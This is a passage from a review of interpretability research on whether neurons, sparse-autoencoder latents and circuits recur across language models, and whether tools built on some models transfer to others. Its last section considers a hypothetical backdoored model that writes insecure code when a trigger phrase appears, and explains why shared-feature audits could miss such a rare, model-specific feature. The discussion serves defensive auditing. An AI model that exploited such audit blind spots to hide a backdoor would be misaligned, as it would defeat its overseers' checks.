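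Their result suggests that latents with counterparts are arranged similarly across models, but it doesn't show how many latents have counterparts. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, which raised the scores significantly. They also discarded pairs with no strongly activating word in common and pairs in which several latents shared a partner.

### Repeating the measurement on one model

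In Wang and colleagues' results, the mean best correlation was only 0.806 even when both sets of SAEs were trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied this problem directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights.

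Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one-to-one to maximise their total similarity, once for encoders and once for decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the overlap only a little. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

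The overlap depended heavily on the design of the SAE. It fell as the number of latents rose and increased with longer training. SAEs that penalise the sum of latent strengths, like the one described earlier, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used the penalty and fewer latents, and found overlaps above 90%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many recurred in almost every SAE,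 and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

The stable latents carried most of the information GPT-2 needed for its predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from an SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and found that the model's predictions became considerably worse. Removing four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their lower firing rate, had a modest effect. The unstable latents responded more often to surface patterns, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words.

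The unstable latents did not recur individually, but their directions lay in much the same subspace in each run. We would expect this if part of GPT-2's activation space had no unique set of features and each SAE learned different axes for it. The overlap alone is not conclusive, because the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and even unrelated subspaces of that size overlap considerably. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another.

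Some of the disagreement may come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data from one layer of Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It uses the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose, and also reports how often the encoder and decoder pairings merely gave the same partner. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and ReLU is the type with the penalty.

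| SAE type and criterion | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, same partner | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| BatchTopK, same partner and both cosines above 0.7 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU, same partner | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| ReLU, same partner and both cosines above 0.7 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

The SAEs accurately reconstructed the model's activations long before their latents met the strict standard, so good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible latents. More data clearly helps but may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents as the data grows, but the proof assumes that a unique best set of latents exists and that training finds it. The first assumption fails in a subspace without unique axes.

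Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that a unique set exists. They show mathematically that if a model is built from a fixed set of sparse features, a small SAE should recover the most common ones and larger SAEs should add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. These results and Gerasimov and colleagues' stable group both suggest that a core set of latents is reproducible. The remaining latents could be rare features that SAEs recover unreliably, arbitrary axes in a shared subspace, or a mixture of the two.

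### Separating the models from the instrument

If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 42% of their latents, two models with identical features might also show a match of only about 42%. A low match is therefore not enough to conclude that the models differ. The right ceiling for comparison is the agreement between separate SAEs trained on a single model, not 100%.

In Wang and colleagues' results, latents from two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model have a mean correlation of 0.806. The mean falls to 0.725 for two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and to 0.681 when one of the two models is Mamba. The shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is therefore 0.194 within one model and 0.275 between two Pythia models, so about 70% of the apparent difference between the Pythia models arises without any change of model. This share is approximate because correlations need not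 be additive.

The additional 0.081 could come from features that only one of the models has, or from features that both have but one represents more weakly, so that an SAE is less likely to find them in that model. Training one SAE jointly on both models would avoid the matching step but would require its own assumptions.

SAEs can also make models look more alike than they are, because two SAEs with the same design and training text may share artefacts of the method. Gerasimov and colleagues note that even SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can yield latents with plausible automatic descriptions. A sensible-looking latent found in two models is better evidence of a shared feature if it also affects both models' predictions in the same way.

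### Why the percentages are not on one scale

The neuron and SAE latent figures for Pythia-160M measure different kinds of overlap. About 1.3% of its neurons are universal across separately trained models, while 42% of its latents are shared between two SAEs trained on that one model. Reading a neuron's activation requires no fitting, so the equivalent figure for neurons within one model would be 100%. For the same reason, the low neuron rate cannot be due to an unreliable extraction method, whereas a low latent rate could be.

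The studies also define a match differently:

| Study | What it compares | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in different models | Best activation correlation exceeds that of random mixtures by more than 0.5 | 1–5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Latents of SAEs on one model | One-to-one partner, with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30–42% |
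| Gerasimov and colleagues | Latents of SAEs on one model | Any latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Latents of SAEs with less data and a 500M-token reference | Same rule as Paulo and Belrose | 2–29% for BatchTopK |

A cosine of 0.7 and an excess correlation of 0.5 measure different things. The cosine compares weights, and it is meaningful here only because both SAEs describe the same activation space; separately trained models have different coordinates. The excess correlation compares activity and subtracts a baseline. The matching criterion alone can change a result substantially. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison at 5 million tokens, the match rate for the same pair of BatchTopK SAEs is 67% if high cosines are not required and 2% if they are.

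Researchers can only tell whether latents are more universal than neurons by measuring both in the same way. Bricken and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared only two one-layer models and had no chance baseline. A fair test on the GPT-2 models would use the same correlation measure and the same kind of baseline for neurons and latents. Researchers would also need to train several SAEs on each model to establish how much agreement is possible.

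## Carrying interpretability results from one model to another

Olah and colleagues thought universality would determine what kind of interpretability research made sense. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". The hypothesis might also be partly true, in which case some lessons would carry over between models and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

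Gurnee and colleagues also argued that if circuits differ completely between models, researchers would do better to build automated methods they can rerun on every model than to spend a great deal of labour working out one circuit by hand. They added that if only some features recur across models, those are probably more fundamental, and researchers should study them first.

A more direct way to test which of these possibilities is true is to try a finding or tool from one model on another. Match rates for neurons and latents don't settle the question, because a result may be reusable even when no individual units match closely.

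### Entropy neurons outside GPT-2

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, carried findings about entropy neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues had described in GPT-2, over to other models. They first worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 small, which turns a final vector of 768 numbers into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions in that vector have almost no effect on any score, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. This increases the vector's magnitude, so the final normalisation step scales it down more, which shrinks all the scores. For example, if there were only two possible tokens, scores of 4 and 2 would give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and halving both scores would change these to 73% and 27%.

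Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect depends on normalisation. They fixed the neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the experiment while holding the normalisation constant. If the first change is the total effect (TE) and the second is the direct effect (DE), the share that depends on normalisation is 1 − DE/TE.

"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports that entropy neurons like those in GPT-2 small also appear in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The share of their effect that passes through the final LayerNorm was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Training choices may explain some of the difference. Entropy neurons write to directions that have little effect on the logits, and of two versions of Pythia-160M, the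 one trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues reused a description of a mechanism and a recipe for finding it, rather than matching neurons by their activations. They had to run the recipe on each model. The description and recipe are close to what an entry in a periodic table would provide, and they work even if very few neurons have close counterparts in other models. But entropy neurons are a favourable case, because their unusual weights make them easy to find and they rely on a final normalisation step that all these models have. A neuron for some topic in the middle of a network might be much harder to find in another model.

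### One set of latents for several models

Searching for one type of neuron at a time is slow. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one SAE on four language models from different developers, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models share a set of 32,768 latents, but each has its own encoder and decoder.

The models divide text into tokens differently, so Ognev and colleagues compared activations only at points where all four had read the same text. The TopK SAE keeps 128 latents at each point. In about half of the training steps, it chooses the latents with the highest total strength across the four models, after putting the models on a common scale. In the other half, it uses the strengths from one randomly chosen model. Training penalises each decoder's errors in reconstructing its own model's activations, both from that model's strengths and from the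 strengths computed for each of the other models.

When each model ran alone, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance in its activations on average, or 96.6% as much as the 83.1% explained by an SAE trained only on that model. To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues froze the shared latents and trained only a new encoder and decoder, which took about an hour on one GPU. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards, the shared SAE explained 97–98% as much of its variance as a dedicated SAE. It also reached 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three-quarters of its blocks. Researchers can keep their existing descriptions of the latents, so they don't have to label them again.

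In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions that isn't divided into sparse latents. Each model has a pair of linear adapters that translate its activations into the space and back. They trained the space on four models, froze it, and then added OLMo-2-7B by training only its adapters.

They tested whether tools built for the other models also worked on OLMo. One was the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as toxicity from a model's activations. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Across nine properties, probes trained on the first four models averaged 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. Transfer was weakest for social bias, where the score fell from at least 0.956 to 0.853. Another tool, built for Qwen2.5-7B, describes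 activations in words. From these descriptions, a text classifier correctly identified which of nine categories an input came from 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 84.9% for OLMo.

These results apply to models that Kim and colleagues had already found compatible. They first fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, and tested whether it could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for every model they kept, and at most 5% for every model they rejected. The rejected models are evidence that this kind of transfer doesn't work for every model.

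### Agreement that comes from training

Both methods train the models' encodings to agree, so the resulting agreement comes partly from the training. Ognev and colleagues measured this effect in an earlier, smaller version of their experiment by removing the penalty for errors in reconstructing one model's activations from another's. The SAE still explained almost as much variance, but the correlation between different models' activations of the same latent fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Two SAEs can therefore describe the same models equally well but suggest quite different levels of universality.

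Choosing latents jointly can also inflate the correlation. Suppose a latent is on for a fraction *p* of tokens, and the SAE always switches it on for both models at once. When it is on, its strengths in the two models are independent, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The correlation over all tokens is

ρ = (1 − *p*)*m*² / [(1 − *p*)*m*² + *s*²]

If the latent is on for 1% of tokens and *s* is half of *m*, the correlation is 0.80, even though the strengths are unrelated. All of the correlation comes from the match in when the latent is on.

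Ognev and colleagues ran each model separately and used that model's own encoder to select the latents. For each latent, they found the 50 places in a text where it was most active in each model and counted how many of these places were the same across models. The median for SharedSAE was 33.5 when latents were selected jointly and 31.5 when they were selected separately. For SPARC, an earlier method that always selects latents jointly during training, the median fell from 34 to 0, largely because one model's encoder used only about a quarter of the latents when it ran alone. For separately trained SAEs whose latents were matched afterwards, the median was 13.5.

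At a typical point in the text, all four encoders selected the same 59 of their 128 latents. Those 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance, nearly as much as each model's own 59 strongest latents (74.6%). Most of what SharedSAE captures is therefore available in all four models, and the agreement doesn't depend on selecting latents jointly.

However, the encoders had already been trained to produce matching outputs before Ognev and colleagues ran them separately. In the earlier example of two models that store a map position along different axes, joint training could teach both encoders to output north–south and east–west positions, even if one model's own neurons follow the diagonals. Their outputs would then match perfectly when each encoder was run alone. A shared SAE therefore can't distinguish shared features from a shared subspace. This limitation matters a great deal for the universality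 hypothesis, though hardly at all for reusing the label "far north".

Models may also use the same latent differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well descriptions of latents fitted each model. Scores for clarity, or how clearly a description identified when a latent was active, had a correlation of 0.93 across models, but scores for faithfulness, which concerns the latent's effect on the model's output, had a correlation of only 0.37. Only about 17% of the latents had a shared description that passed the clarity threshold in at least one model, so the shared set is far from a complete catalogue of meanings.

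### Whether circuits carry over

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* describes the evidence on circuits as mixed. Several kinds of attention head recur in different language models, including induction heads and successor heads, which continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week. Wang and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba. But it is hard to say how much two circuits can differ and still count as the same one, a problem Trott raises in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

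*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. In Qwen models of different sizes, a small set of attention heads writes the signal needed for the answer. In other model families, the signal appears much earlier and is spread over many components. All these models can do the task, but they do it in different ways, so similar behaviour is poor evidence of a similar implementation.

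The families differ in where the signal arises and how concentrated it is, but they may still use the same algorithms, since two networks could carry out the same steps at different depths. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different structures worked about equally well within a single model. The consistency among Qwen models is also less impressive than consistency between models from different developers would be, because models in one family tend to have similar designs and training.

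Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, reached a more positive result for pairs of large vision models. They trained a common set of sparse features across many layers of both models, then pruned each model's circuit for recognising a class, such as rabbits, to find the features it needed. Both circuits typically kept a few hundred of the same features, which were enough for 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy. Hundreds of other shared features remained in only one model's circuit, so a feature can be present in both models but important to only one. They also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model.

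The two studies are compatible. The language study compared the components that carry a signal, whereas the vision study fitted a common set of features to both models and then tested which ones each model depended on. The vision study's method might find shared features in language models even where the important attention heads are in different places, although, as usual with joint training, the training itself would produce some of the agreement.

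### Larger models

The GPT-2 study covered models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and larger models might be more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this for the predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. If two models trained from different seeds give the next token *s* probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

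KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

This measure of difference is zero when the models' predictions are identical. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token is, then diverged as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

This gives some reason to expect more agreement at larger sizes, but it concerns only outputs, and a model with 410 million parameters is still small. Models agreed most about common tokens, while their predictions for rare ones were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. Individual neurons may also become harder to match as models grow, even if predictions become more similar, since GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small.

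Researchers who build shared tools differ in how broadly they claim those tools apply. Kim and colleagues added ten more models with 1.24 to 14.8 billion parameters and concluded that their interface "transfers across scale". The shared space identified the matching text at least 99.9% of the time for each model. But all ten came from families that the space already covered, and identifying a text is much easier than representing all its features in the same way. Ognev and colleagues say their method has not been tested on larger models or on languages other than English.

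Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disputes the common assumption that circuits become harder to analyse as models grow. The paper compares Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and finds that circuits are much more concentrated and stable with grouped-query attention than with standard attention at a similar size. In grouped-query attention, several attention heads share part of their computation. If this finding is right, a model's design may be a better guide than its size to whether a circuit analysis will carry over. But the two families also differ in their training data, so attention may not fully explain the result.

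### What an auditor could miss

With reusable tools, checking new models for known problems would take much less work. For example, Kim and colleagues' probe for harmful requests, trained on other models, scored 0.970 on OLMo without any labelled examples from it. This is useful when developers release models faster than researchers can study each one from scratch.

An audit may need to find something peculiar to one model. Suppose a developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, has made a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. The model may have a feature for that phrase that no other model has, and a catalogue of features common to many models won't include it.

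Joint training makes a feature that exists in only one model harder to find. When SharedSAE adds up strengths across four models, a feature with a scaled strength of 0.1 in each totals 0.4. A feature in only one model would need a scaled strength of 0.4 there to match it. Selecting latents from one model at a time in half of the steps reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

Rarity is another problem. If the phrase appears once in every million tokens, SharedSAE's 3.9 million training positions would include about four examples. A test on 100,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of including none. Missing the feature would barely change the variance explained, so a good reconstruction score is only weak evidence that the SAE learned it.

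Ognev and colleagues' figures show that it is hard to identify latents specific to one model. On 100,000 tokens, 10,776 latents were regularly used by all four models and 1,144 by only one, while 19,190 were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens in every model. Of the latents that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22% still did in the larger sample, 36% turned out to be shared, and 42% fell below the 0.1% threshold. An auditor who searched for unusual latents this way would get many false leads and could easily overlook rare features.

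Kim and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. When they add a model, they train its adapters to match the average encoding of the original models on the same text, which treats anything unusual about the new model as an error. A second part of the training encourages the adapters to preserve the model's own activations, but OLMo's adapters recovered only 73% of the variance after normalisation. A probe in the shared space can't detect anything the adapters lose.

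A tool that reads only a model's middle layers could also miss differences that may arise in later layers. Kim and colleagues took activations from halfway through one model, translated them, and fed them into the upper layers of another. The combined model predicted the same next token as the second model alone 72–88% of the time, depending on the pair. When the first half came from Llama and the second from Qwen, the combined model identified itself as Qwen.

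Researchers can look for differences between a model and its fine-tuned version by training one SAE on both and searching for latents that only one model uses. This works best when a trusted earlier version exists. Without one, an auditor could use shared latents to account for the familiar part of the model and then train several SAEs on that model alone, since any single SAE is likely to miss latents that others find.
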